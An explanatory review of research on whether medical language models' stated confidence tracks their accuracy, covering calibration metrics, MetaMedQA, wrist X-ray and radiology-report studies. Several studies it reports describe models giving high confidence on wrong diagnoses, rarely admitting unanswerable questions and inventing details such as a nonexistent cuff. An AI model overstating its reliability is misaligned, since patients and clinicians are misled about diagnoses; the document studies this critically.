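# Whether medical language models know the limits of their diagnoses

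## What it means for a model to know its diagnostic limits

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now suggest diagnoses, explain test results and advise people whether to see a doctor. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also read X-rays, scans and photographs of skin. Whether these models know their own limits is a separate question from how accurate they are. A model that knew its limits would state less confidence, ask for a further test, or pass the case to a clinician when it was likely to be wrong. Psychologists call monitoring one's own judgments metacognition. Nazzal (2026) uses the term in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* but leaves aside the philosophical question of "true" metacognition. The study tests behaviour, namely whether the confidence a model reports rises and falls with the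 strength of the evidence and with the correctness of the answer.

In a hypothetical case, a woman falls off her bicycle onto an outstretched hand. Her wrist hurts, a hospital X-rays it, and the doctor on duty sees no break. At home she uploads the image to a chatbot and asks whether she has broken anything.

### One wrist and three limits

After such a fall, doctors worry most about the scaphoid, a small bone at the thumb side of the wrist. An X-ray is the right first test. In *Interdisciplinary consensus statements on imaging of scaphoid fractures* (Dietrich, Teh and colleagues, 2026), twenty-eight radiologists answered questions from nineteen hand surgeons, and twenty-seven endorsed starting with an X-ray. The same document cites a false-negative rate of 16% to 19%, so the first X-ray misses roughly one scaphoid fracture in six. X-rays are most likely to miss fractures whose two sides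 have not moved apart, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Computed Tomography for Radiographically Occult Scaphoid Fractures*. *An Umbrella Review and Updated Meta-Analysis of Imaging Modalities* defines an occult fracture as one that none of the available X-ray views shows at first but that later imaging reveals. Missing a fracture matters because blood enters the scaphoid from its far end, so a break across the middle can cut off blood to the near part, which may then die or fail to heal.

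Even the best reader cannot find a fracture line that the X-ray did not record, so the remedy is a different test. All twenty-eight radiologists backed MRI or CT where suspicion of an occult fracture remains. How far a normal X-ray should lower that suspicion depends on how strong it was beforehand. However, *Outcome of follow-up computed tomography of suspected occult scaphoid fracture* warns that readers who rely too heavily on bruising inside the bone on MRI may treat injuries that did not need it, and some doctors oppose routine MRI after a normal X-ray for fear of overdiagnosis.

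The chatbot is also limited by having only one picture and one question. A doctor in the room would press the hollow at the base of the thumb (the anatomical snuffbox) and push the thumb back along its length. *Dual-energy CT in the diagnosis of occult acute scaphoid injury* lists pain in response to either as a sign pointing to the scaphoid. The picture shows neither finding, and the woman hasn't said how she landed or whether the hospital took the extra views that show the scaphoid best. A further scan is no substitute for these facts, and the chatbot could learn most of them by asking.

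Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* that a diagnosis can fit all the available facts even when there are too few facts to support it. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. One hypothetical model diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98 out of 100, then has to retract the diagnosis when the patient mentions diarrhoea. A better model stays at 60 while it asks questions, and settles on gastroenteritis at 90 only after learning that the patient's wife and daughter fell ill after the same restaurant lunch. To study this, Ren and colleagues give a model increasing portions of each case, from a single exchange or sentence up to the complete record, and check whether its confidence and accuracy rise together.

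Nazzal builds diagnostic limits into his invented patients, who have either probable Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive trouble caused by depression. Some descriptions leave out informative evidence, such as the family's account or the cognitive testing. Others contain conflicting signs, and a third group has evenly balanced evidence. For the balanced cases, he does not count any diagnosis as correct and instead checks whether the model reports that more information is needed and whether its confidence drops.

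If the film does show a faint line across the scaphoid and the woman has described her fall and her pain in full, the model has the information it needs but may still fail to see the line. This is a limit of the model itself, and human readers have it too. Dietrich and colleagues cite a trial of a commercial fracture-detection program (not a language model) that raised radiologists' sensitivity for wrist and hand fractures, the share of real fractures they found, from 0.66 to 0.70, with no loss of specificity. The program adds nothing to the film, so the extra fractures must have left some trace on it that the radiologists had missed. The 30% they still missed may include both fractures that the films did not record and fractures that nobody noticed, and sensitivity does not distinguish between them.

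A model can respect one of these limits and miss another. The warning about normal scaphoid X-rays is standard medical teaching, so a chatbot may well repeat it and recommend an MRI. The same chatbot might overlook an obvious break on that film in the radius, the larger forearm bone at the wrist, and so miss the limit of its own ability despite respecting the limit of the test. Another chatbot might read films very well, report with well-founded confidence that this one shows no fracture line, and then tell the woman that her wrist is not broken. A third might ask whether pressing the hollow hurts, learn that it hurts badly, and still treat the normal film as final. Tests of medical models usually probe one limit at a time, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

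### How to obtain a confidence figure

To act on a model's limits case by case, a clinic needs a figure that tracks the model's reliability. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model. Nazzal instructs the model to return its diagnosis, a number from 0 to 100, and a yes or no on whether it needs more information. His instructions define the number as the probability that the diagnosis is correct, given only the information provided. Without such a definition, "80" could mean a probability, a grade for the quality of the evidence, or nothing in particular. Models can also express confidence in words. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between having a model report a number and inferring one from hedges such as "probably" or "I am not certain". Asking takes almost no extra computation, since the figure arrives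 with the answer. But the model produces the figure the same way it produces the rest of its text, and nothing in that process ties the figure to how often the model has been right.

Another method measures confidence from the probabilities a model computes, rather than from what it writes about itself. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every candidate token. If it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as its confidence. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (visual question answering), Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty as the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which requires only one run of the model. A letter with probability 0.9 scores 0.11, and a letter with probability 0.5 scores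 0.69.

The method fits short answers best. A written diagnosis spans many tokens, and someone has to decide how to combine their probabilities, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. The result depends on wording as well as on medicine, because "scaphoid fracture" and "broken scaphoid" split the probability of the same diagnosis. Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they write out intermediate steps that argue for an answer before they give its letter. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, observe that the decision of such a model runs through many steps and no longer rests on the prediction of one token.

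The probability of a token is also different from the probability of a disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that next-word probability is not pre-test probability. Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result is known.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count the answers. If seven of ten runs give a scaphoid fracture, the model's sample consistency is 70%. Fazla and colleagues run each question ten times. They also shuffle the order of the options up to four times, so that a habit of picking the first option is not mistaken for agreement about the diagnosis.

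Semantic entropy refines the count. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "scaphoid fracture" and "broken scaphoid" count as the same answer, and then measures how widely the runs spread over the groups. If *p* is the share of runs in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all groups. It is zero when every run agrees in meaning, and it grows as the answers spread out. In the ten runs above, seven gave a scaphoid fracture. If the other three all give a sprain, the entropy is 0.61 (with natural logarithms). If they give a sprain, an inflamed tendon and a broken radius, it is 0.94. Sample consistency is 70% in both cases, but the entropy is higher in the second because the other three answers differ from each other.

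The methods a hospital can use depend on what the seller of the model reveals. A hospital can use all of them with an open model, whose files anyone can download. The leading commercial models are closed, meaning that customers send text or images to the company's servers and receive text back. Ren and colleagues sort 27 published confidence methods by the access they need and find that 11 need only the model's output, while 16 need its internal probabilities or states.

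Asking a model how confident it is and running it repeatedly both work on any closed model. Whether semantic entropy does depends on the version. Ren and colleagues place it among the methods that need internal probabilities, since one version uses the probability the model gave to each answer. Fazla and colleagues compute it from counts alone, as in the wrist example, and *CAR* (2026), a paper on ranking documents for language models, notes that the generated text is enough to estimate it.

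Token probabilities are the method that customers of closed models mostly cannot use. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) already described the approach as inapplicable to many of them, and access to the newest models is narrow:

- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove any request for token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow reasoning to be off, which rules the method out for both. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow it.
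- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers reach Claude models with OpenAI's tools. The layer ignores requests for token probabilities and leaves the field for them empty.
- For Google the evidence is thinner. A developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reported on Google's forum that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the probabilities while Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. An unsigned reply confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them.

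Users can still run a question repeatedly under these restrictions, but less easily. According to OpenAI's guide, the settings that control randomness are also unavailable when reasoning is on, so a user can repeat a question but cannot choose how much the answers vary. Anthropic's layer returns one answer per request, so ten runs take ten requests. In either case, ten runs cost about ten times as much as one.

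The methods also differ in which of the three limits they can detect. Suppose ten runs on the cyclist's normal X-ray all report no fracture. Sample consistency is 100% and semantic entropy is zero, but every run used the same X-ray, which may have missed a broken scaphoid. Agreement measures how stable the model's answer is. It can show that the model's answers vary over a faint line, but it can't show what the X-ray failed to record unless the question is about the bone rather than the film and some of the runs mention a possible occult fracture. Token probabilities have the same limitation.

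A model's stated confidence could in principle cover all three limits if the model is asked the right question. "How sure are you that this film shows no fracture?" and "How sure are you that this woman has no fracture?" should get different answers because a film can miss a fracture, so a model that answers 95% to both has not accounted for the limit of the test. Nazzal's separate yes-or-no question about further information serves a similar purpose, since a diagnosis can be the better of two options on the available evidence and still be a poor basis for treatment.

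### How to judge the figure

A model's confidence figures can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence should be correct. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* explains that medicine needs calibration because overconfidence can lead to unsafe recommendations, while underconfidence makes a sound answer less useful and erodes trust. Discrimination is how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. Nazzal makes the same distinction in psychological terms, calling the gap between average confidence and accuracy "metacognitive bias" and the ability to tell correct answers from mistakes "metacognitive sensitivity."

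Researchers summarise the two properties with three scores. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Zero is best. The Brier score squares the difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages the squares, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because doctors know AUROC as a measure of how well a test separates the sick from the healthy, Nazzal writes AUROC2 when it measures how well confidence separates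 right answers from wrong ones.

An invented example shows how the scores can diverge. Three models diagnose the same ten patients, and each gets six right and four wrong. They differ only in the confidence they attach to their diagnoses.

| Model | Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | What a clinic can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten cases | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | Accept all ten answers or none |
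| B | 90% on five cases, all right; 50% on five, one right | 0.20 | 0.13 | about 0.92 | Accept five answers without error, refer five |
| C | 60% on all ten cases | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | Accept all ten answers or none |

Model A assigns 90% confidence to each of its ten answers, but only six are right, so its ECE is 0.30. Its confidence is off by 0.1 on each right answer and by 0.9 on each wrong one, which gives a mean squared error (Brier score) of 0.33. Because every answer has the same confidence, every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

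Model B's ten answers fall into two groups of five. At 90% confidence it gets all five right, a gap of 0.10, and at 50% it gets one right, a gap of 0.30. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.20. The Brier score is the average of five squared errors of 0.01 and five of 0.25, which is 0.13. For AUROC, there are 24 ways to pair one of the six right answers with one of the four wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs and ties in the other 4. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92.

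Model C assigns 60% confidence to every diagnosis and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help a doctor identify which four of ten patients have the wrong diagnosis, because it is the same for all of them.

The differences between the models matter in practice when the clinic decides which patients the model handles. Abstention means that a system declines to answer. Deferral means that it also passes the case to a clinician, whereas abstention alone would leave the cyclist at home with a painful wrist. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. Suppose the clinic lets a model answer whenever its confidence is at least 80% and defers the rest. Model B then answers five cases, for a coverage of 50%, and gets them all right. Its five deferred cases include all four of its errors, so the clinician checks only one correct answer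 unnecessarily. Model A answers everything and makes four errors, while model C defers everything. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 55%, model C answers all ten cases and also makes four errors. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a needless referral, but at any threshold, models A and C each either answer all ten cases or defer all ten.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair. Someone with a record of model B's past answers could read its 90% as 100% and its 50% as 20%. On these ten cases, the ECE would fall to 0 and the Brier score to 0.08, while AUROC would stay at 0.92 because the order of the cases would not change. To show that the repair works, the record would have to come from other patients. The same repair would not help model C, which gives all ten patients 60%, because any replacement for that number would also be the same for all ten.

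The Brier score combines both properties, so it is a fair overall measure but doesn't show which property is at fault. When all the answers in a group carry the same confidence, the score splits exactly into a calibration part (the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy) and a part that reflects how mixed right and wrong answers are within each group. The two parts are 0.09 and 0.24 for model A, 0.05 and 0.08 for model B, and 0 and 0.24 for model C. Model B has the best (lowest) total, although model C is better calibrated.

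Calibration still matters, because AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores are ranked. Model B would keep its 0.92 if it stated 99% on the five good cases and 98% on the five bad ones, and a doctor who saw "98%" beside a patient's diagnosis would have good reason to accept it. Fazla and colleagues therefore advise choosing a method for its discrimination if the system will use the scores to decide when to abstain, and for its calibration if clinicians will read them.

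ECE and the Brier score are defined only for figures between 0 and 1. Stated confidence and sample consistency are percentages, but semantic entropy and the logarithm of a token probability are not, so Fazla and colleagues rescale the raw scores, using a ceiling taken from 1,000 separate questions. A different rescaling would give the same model a different ECE, but would barely change its AUROC as long as the order of the answers stayed the same.

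The ten patients are also too few to show whether a model's stated confidence is reliable. A model that is right only 55% of the time when its stated confidence is 90% would still get five out of five such cases right about one time in twenty.

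## The case that models lack the self-knowledge medicine needs

Several research groups have tested models on far more than ten patients and concluded that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its reliability. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, argue that high exam scores hide this weakness. Models have matched experts on medical board exams, but an exam question normally has a right answer among its options and enough information to find it. Neither is guaranteed with a patient, so a doctor has to notice when none of the diagnoses under consideration fits, when nobody could make a diagnosis from the facts at hand, or when the case calls for knowledge the doctor lacks. A model that answers confidently in all these situations is dangerous however well it does in exams, and good exam results make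 it more dangerous because they give people a reason to believe it.

### MetaMedQA and the organ that does not exist

To test for this weakness, Griot and colleagues built MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 multiple-choice medical questions, and ran twelve models on it. The choices include "None of the above", which is correct for questions whose medical options are all wrong, and "I don't know or cannot answer", which is correct for questions the model has no way of answering. The researchers also collected a confidence score with each answer to see how accuracy varied with confidence.

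Some of the unanswerable questions concern the Glianorex, an organ that Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2024) invented for an earlier experiment, reported in *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models*, to separate medical knowledge from skill at taking tests. GPT-4 wrote a textbook about the organ, and the questions came from that textbook. A model that has never seen the textbook cannot know the answers, however much real medicine it has learned.

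*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) reproduces one of these questions, about who is most at risk of "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder". Option A is a male healthcare worker in a city, with a strong family history and a variant in the gene for an invented enzyme. Option B is a female teacher in the countryside with no family history and no known genetic risk. The next two options are also people, and the final two let the model decline.

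GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, did best at recognising unanswerable questions, choosing "I don't know or cannot answer" on 3.7% of those in the 1,373-question benchmark. Griot and colleagues score questions with a missing answer separately. Hills describes the 3.7% more loosely, as the rate at which GPT-4o recognised its own limits through either option. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint that reran the benchmark on two other OpenAI models, gives 25.9% and 56.2% for the same measure. All three percentages are consistent with a total of 162 unanswerable questions, which would mean that GPT-4o recognised six of them.

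The score does not penalize false alarms. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would get 100%, so a high score is good only if the model also answers ordinary questions well. GPT-4o had the opposite problem and almost never declined to answer.

Griot and colleagues report significant deficiencies in all twelve models they tested, which gave confident answers even when the correct option was missing. They call this a "critical disconnect between perceived and actual capabilities". Other researchers have since run similar tests with images, using none-of-the-above questions about scans and questions about images they did not attach.

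### X-rays, radiology reports and trick questions

A model that reads an X-ray usually has no "I don't know" option, so its stated confidence has to signal when it may be wrong. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) gave 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Half the children had a fracture. For each image, the models had to report whether there was a fracture and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

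The models, all 2024 versions, did little better than chance. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of fractures a model finds and the share of unbroken wrists it clears, was 0.50 for GPT-4o and Claude and 0.55 for Gemini. A conventional image-recognition network, which the researchers had trained on films of other children from the same hospital, reached 0.82. Most of the fractures were therefore detectable on the films, but the language models failed to find them.

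Gemini returned a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude's median confidence was 95 when it reported no fracture, although it missed three quarters of the children with displaced or complete fractures, the more severe kind. GPT-4o mostly gave high confidence scores when it answered "yes" and low ones when it answered "no", as if it were rating the chance of a fracture rather than the chance that its answer was right.

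Haupt and colleagues combined each answer with its confidence into a single score for the likelihood of a fracture. The AUROCs were 0.49 for GPT-4o and Claude and 0.52 for Gemini, all close to chance. They measure how well the score separates broken wrists from unbroken ones, so they don't directly test whether confidence tracks accuracy. The formula also counts a "no" at low confidence as evidence for a fracture, so the score may misrepresent GPT-4o's confidence ratings. Comparing average confidence on right and wrong answers is a more direct check. Gemini averaged 90.0 on both, while Claude averaged 79.0 on right answers and 79.2 on wrong ones. GPT-4o's average confidence was higher on wrong answers (65.4) than on right ones (56.1).

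If a model is guessing on every image, nothing distinguishes its correct guesses from its wrong ones, so even perfect self-knowledge would have done little for these comparisons. The model could still show that it was guessing by reporting a confidence of about 50 every time, which makes Gemini's constant 90 the more damaging result. Haupt and colleagues concede that they used a single prompt with no worked examples, and that models are sensitive to wording. They doubt that this explains the confidence scores, because the models did not follow the instructions for the scale whichever answer they gave.

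*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models' confidence on a task they do well, answering patients' questions about written radiology reports. Poor self-judgment may be more surprising here than in models that can't read a film. The researchers generated 2,000 questions from 200 reports by a Boston hospital. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all 12,000 answers. Radiologists reviewed a tenth of them, and their final verdicts matched Gemini's grades 90.5% of the time.

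Grok's answers were accurate and complete 94.9% of the time, Claude's 93.8% and GPT-4o mini's 83.9%. Across the three models, accuracy was highest on questions about the meaning of medical terms (98.1%) and lowest on those about diagnostic confidence (82.3%). A few answers contained clinically significant misinformation. In one case, a model that had been given the patient's age, 87, described a rib fracture that the report did not confirm.

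Most of these dangerous errors came with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10: 106 of 113 for GPT-4o mini (93.8%), 16 of 26 for Claude (61.5%) and all 7 for Grok. These counts add up to 146 errors, although the study's abstract gives 131. Shin and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence is an unreliable guide to clinical safety.

How strongly these percentages count against the models depends on how often the models rated their answers 8 or higher overall, which can be calculated from the study's error rates. Of all Claude's answers, 5.7% were both inadequate and rated 8 or higher. Of its answers rated 8 or higher, 5.9% were inadequate. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that Claude rated about 97% of its answers 8 or higher. The same calculation gives about 99% for GPT-4o mini, so its confidence hardly fell when it made a dangerous error.

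Claude gave a confidence of 8 or higher to 61.5% of its dangerous errors (16 of 26), compared with about 97% of its answers overall. A clinic that checked every Claude answer rated below 8 would have reviewed about one answer in thirty and caught ten of the 26 errors, while the other sixteen would still have reached patients. Twenty-six errors are too few for a precise estimate, but this is some evidence that low confidence is a warning signal. The signal is easy to miss in the study's main measure, the correlation between confidence and quality across all answers, which never exceeded 0.124.

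*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) looked for overconfidence where a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. The researchers wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA. Many pair a well-known cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which normally raises suspicion of bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. Just over half the questions include an option to seek more information.

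Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, from around the end of 2024, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. In answer to a question about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, o1 claimed that the reading could be taken on the forehead with a special cuff, which does not exist.

Kim and colleagues ran each question fifteen times and measured a model's confidence by how consistently it gave the same answer. The best models were overconfident, repeating their answers more consistently than their accuracy warranted, and smaller models were more overconfident still. The experiment's design probably raised this consistency. The researchers turned off randomness in the models' word choice where they could and varied only the patient's age, by up to ten days, so there was little to make the answers differ between runs. The questions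 were also meant to provoke a strong mistaken reflex, which a model is likely to repeat.

The physicians also made errors, and on 20 of the 100 questions most of them were wrong. On those 20, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% and consistently wrong on 40%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 100 questions is a small set and that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. They were looking for ways in which models fail, so their results don't show how often a model would be confidently wrong about ordinary patients.

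### Whether the tests are fair

The multiple-choice format of MetaMedQA and mARC-QA may cause some of the failures, because it pushes a model to choose. A doctor who lacks information can ask the patient a question, order a test or wait a day. Griot and colleagues concede that controlled multiple-choice questions cannot reproduce the nuanced decisions of clinical practice. Still, MetaMedQA does let a model decline to answer, which takes no more effort than picking a diagnosis.

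The order of the options can also affect a model's score. In *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran mARC-QA several times with the options in different orders. Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 0.11 when the order varied and by 0.02 when it stayed the same. Critics of multiple choice can cite this as evidence that the format distorts results. It also supports Griot's position, because a model whose answer changes with the order of the options had no firm answer.

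The Glianorex is an odd proxy for clinical ignorance. Real medical knowledge cannot answer questions about it, but a doctor's ignorance is rarely so complete. More often the doctor half-remembers a rare disease or hasn't kept up with a new drug. The question about Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder also treats the disease as real and contains enough clues for a sensible guess. Option A includes a family history and a genetic variant, which are risk factors for many real diseases. GPT-4o chose it when Hills tried the question, and justified the choice by analogy with real medicine. A student who loses nothing by guessing would probably choose it too.

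GPT-4o's 3.7% may therefore partly measure exam habits, but those habits can do harm outside an exam. A patient who has misheard the name of a diagnosis needs to learn that no such disease exists, and a fluent explanation of its risk factors would make the confusion worse.

Hills, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, objects that the benchmark stops too early. In July 2025, after GPT-4o had chosen option A, he asked it "Could you be wrong?" It said yes, giving as its first reason that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional, since standard clinical references do not recognise it. Hills got consistent results in more than ten runs, and comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In case GPT-4o's training data had included the Glianorex, he also invented a disease, which the model also identified as fictional.

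He took the prompt from research on human judgment, where asking people why they might be wrong can improve their decisions. In his view, a language model can evaluate a claim only once the claim is in the text it is processing, so it has to give an answer before it can criticise it. On this account, the model contains the relevant knowledge but omits it from its first reply.

Hills's demonstration is good evidence that GPT-4o had some information about the limits of its answer, but much weaker evidence that this information would help in a clinic. All the first answers he examines in detail had something wrong with them. The follow-up question would work as a warning only if the model expressed more doubt after wrong answers than after right ones, and showing this would take a scored trial that includes both.

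The user also has to think to ask. The woman with the sore wrist may well stop reading once the chatbot tells her nothing is broken, and a confident first reply would not prompt her to go on. Hills himself describes commercial models as biased towards concise, confident phrasing that can make users overconfident. He and Griot can both be right, because MetaMedQA tests whether a model indicates the gaps in its knowledge unprompted, while Hills tests whether it can describe them when asked.

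### Reruns on newer models

All twelve models in MetaMedQA date from 2024 or earlier. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* reports results on the same 1,373 questions for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, and for the much stronger GPT-5.5. As in Nazzal's study, each model gave an answer, a confidence figure and a judgment on whether it needed more information.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
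|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did better on every measure, and its AUROC of 0.819 is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no metacognition. But it still failed to notice about a third of the missing answers and 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence on wrong answers remained high. Its ECE almost exactly equals the amount by which its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, so nearly all its miscalibration is overconfidence.

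*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* argues that metacognition is a set of separate abilities, which a model may have to different degrees. The results in the table support this. GPT-4.1 nano was better at recognising unanswerable questions than missing answers, while GPT-5.5 was better at recognising missing answers.

The rise from GPT-4o's 3.7% to GPT-5.5's 56.2% is an unreliable measure of progress. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that got only 56.4% of the questions right, recognised seven times the share of unanswerable ones that GPT-4o had. The new prompt probably accounts for part of the difference, since it made each model consider on every question whether it needed more information. The Glianorex has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have learned during training that it is fictional.

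Warner and colleagues, including Griot, reran MetaMedQA and mARC-QA on 61 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They scored MetaMedQA only for accuracy, so the results don't show whether models were less confident when they were wrong. On mARC-QA, the models averaged 36.8%, compared with 66% for physicians. Many of the models are small, so the average doesn't show whether the strongest now outperform the physicians.

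One of their comparisons does bear on the argument that a model can do well on exams without knowing its own limits. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Increasing it improved results on all but two benchmarks. One of the exceptions was MedHALT-NOTA, a none-of-the-above test, so the extra reasoning that helped the models find right answers elsewhere did not reliably help them notice when the right answer was missing.

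## The case that models carry a usable confidence signal

A confidence figure can be biased and still be useful. The invented model B's percentages were off, but the clinic could use them to decide which cases to refer. Researchers who see value in models' confidence generally concede that models overstate their reliability. They argue that the figures still help separate right answers from wrong ones, that running a model repeatedly recovers more of this information than running it once, and that training can improve the figures. Nazzal makes the first argument most directly, because he tested a model on patients for whom he had set the strength of the evidence in advance.

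### Confidence and the strength of the evidence

Nazzal built his 45 invented patients from a list of weighted clinical features. Slow worsening over years, relatives' reports of decline and recall that does not improve with hints all count towards Alzheimer-type decline. Low mood, poor sleep, fatigue and distress about one's own memory count towards depression. The weights produce five levels of evidence, from strongly Alzheimer-type through balanced to strongly depressive. At each level the information is clear, conflicting or incomplete, with three patients for every combination. Nazzal presented each patient to GPT-4.1 nano three times, varying the order or format of the two diagnoses, for 135 trials. In 108 of them, one diagnosis had more support and counted as correct.

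The model chose correctly in 101 of the 108 trials (93.5%), with an average confidence of 78.4% and an AUROC of 0.876. Confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about 5 points when Nazzal left information out. It was also about 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones after he adjusted for the strength of the evidence, the type of information and the wording of the prompt. That last result matters most for his argument, since a model could get a good AUROC by giving low confidence to cases that look hard.

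The AUROC is uncertain because it compares 101 right answers with only seven wrong ones, so each error determines a seventh of the result. If the model had been more confident in one typical error than in every right answer, the AUROC would have dropped to about 0.75. The seven errors also came from at most five patients, because each patient appeared three times. On MetaMedQA, a much larger and more varied test, the same model had an AUROC of only 0.582. A good AUROC on one pair of diagnoses is therefore weak evidence of how the model's confidence will perform elsewhere in medicine.

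In the balanced cases, where the patient's evidence supported two diagnoses equally, GPT-4.1 nano correctly reported in all 27 trials that it needed more information. But its average confidence in the diagnosis it picked was about 68%, when the evidence justified 50%. A clinic that used the yes-or-no question of whether the model needed more information would have caught all of these cases, while one that accepted any diagnosis with confidence above 60% would have missed many of them.

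Nazzal also estimated how much of the model's diagnostic information was reflected in its confidence figures. The statistic *d*′ measures how well the model tells the two diagnoses apart, and meta-*d*′ measures, on the same scale, how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The two would be equal if the confidence figures reflected all the information used in the diagnosis. *d*′ was 3.46 and meta-*d*′ was 1.07, a ratio of 0.31. Nazzal treats the estimate as exploratory because the model made few errors, but it fits his description of the model's metacognition as partial.

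Very accurate models are also hard to evaluate in this kind of study. GPT-5.5 got all 108 trials right, so its AUROC could not be calculated because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Its average confidence was 78.6%, more than 20 points below its accuracy. A clinic that deferred every answer below 80% would have sent many of its correct diagnoses to a doctor unnecessarily.

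### Asking once, asking repeatedly and combining the two

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes the least computation, but medical researchers have often found sample consistency more informative, which is why Kim and colleagues used it for their trick questions. Measuring consistency between written diagnoses requires a way to decide when two answers agree. A second model can count the matching diagnoses, or a program can score how similar the sentences are. Similarity scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, so even if they rank answers well, they may need recalibrating against past cases before a doctor can read them as probabilities.

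*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had five possible diagnoses and at least one ultrasound image, and some also had X-rays, CT or MRI. Four models answered every case 20 times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100% each time. The society's subscribers, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59% on the same cases.

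The researchers calculated several scores from these runs, including the confidence stated in the first run and the share of runs that gave the most common answer. An entropy score also reflected how the remaining answers were spread, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for an even spread over the five options. The hybrid, which Han and colleagues call the Top Weighted Score, multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs choose diagnosis A at an average of 80%, A scores 48%. If the other eight choose B at an average of 90%, B scores 36%, so the system reports A with 48% confidence.

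In the table, the first figure in each pair is the AUROC (higher is better) and the second is the ECE (lower is better). Accuracy is from the first run.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Share of runs agreeing | Entropy score | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.597 / 0.468 | 0.577 / 0.413 | 0.576 / 0.377 | 0.629 / 0.356 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.706 / 0.340 | 0.668 / 0.304 | 0.671 / 0.266 | 0.676 / 0.192 |
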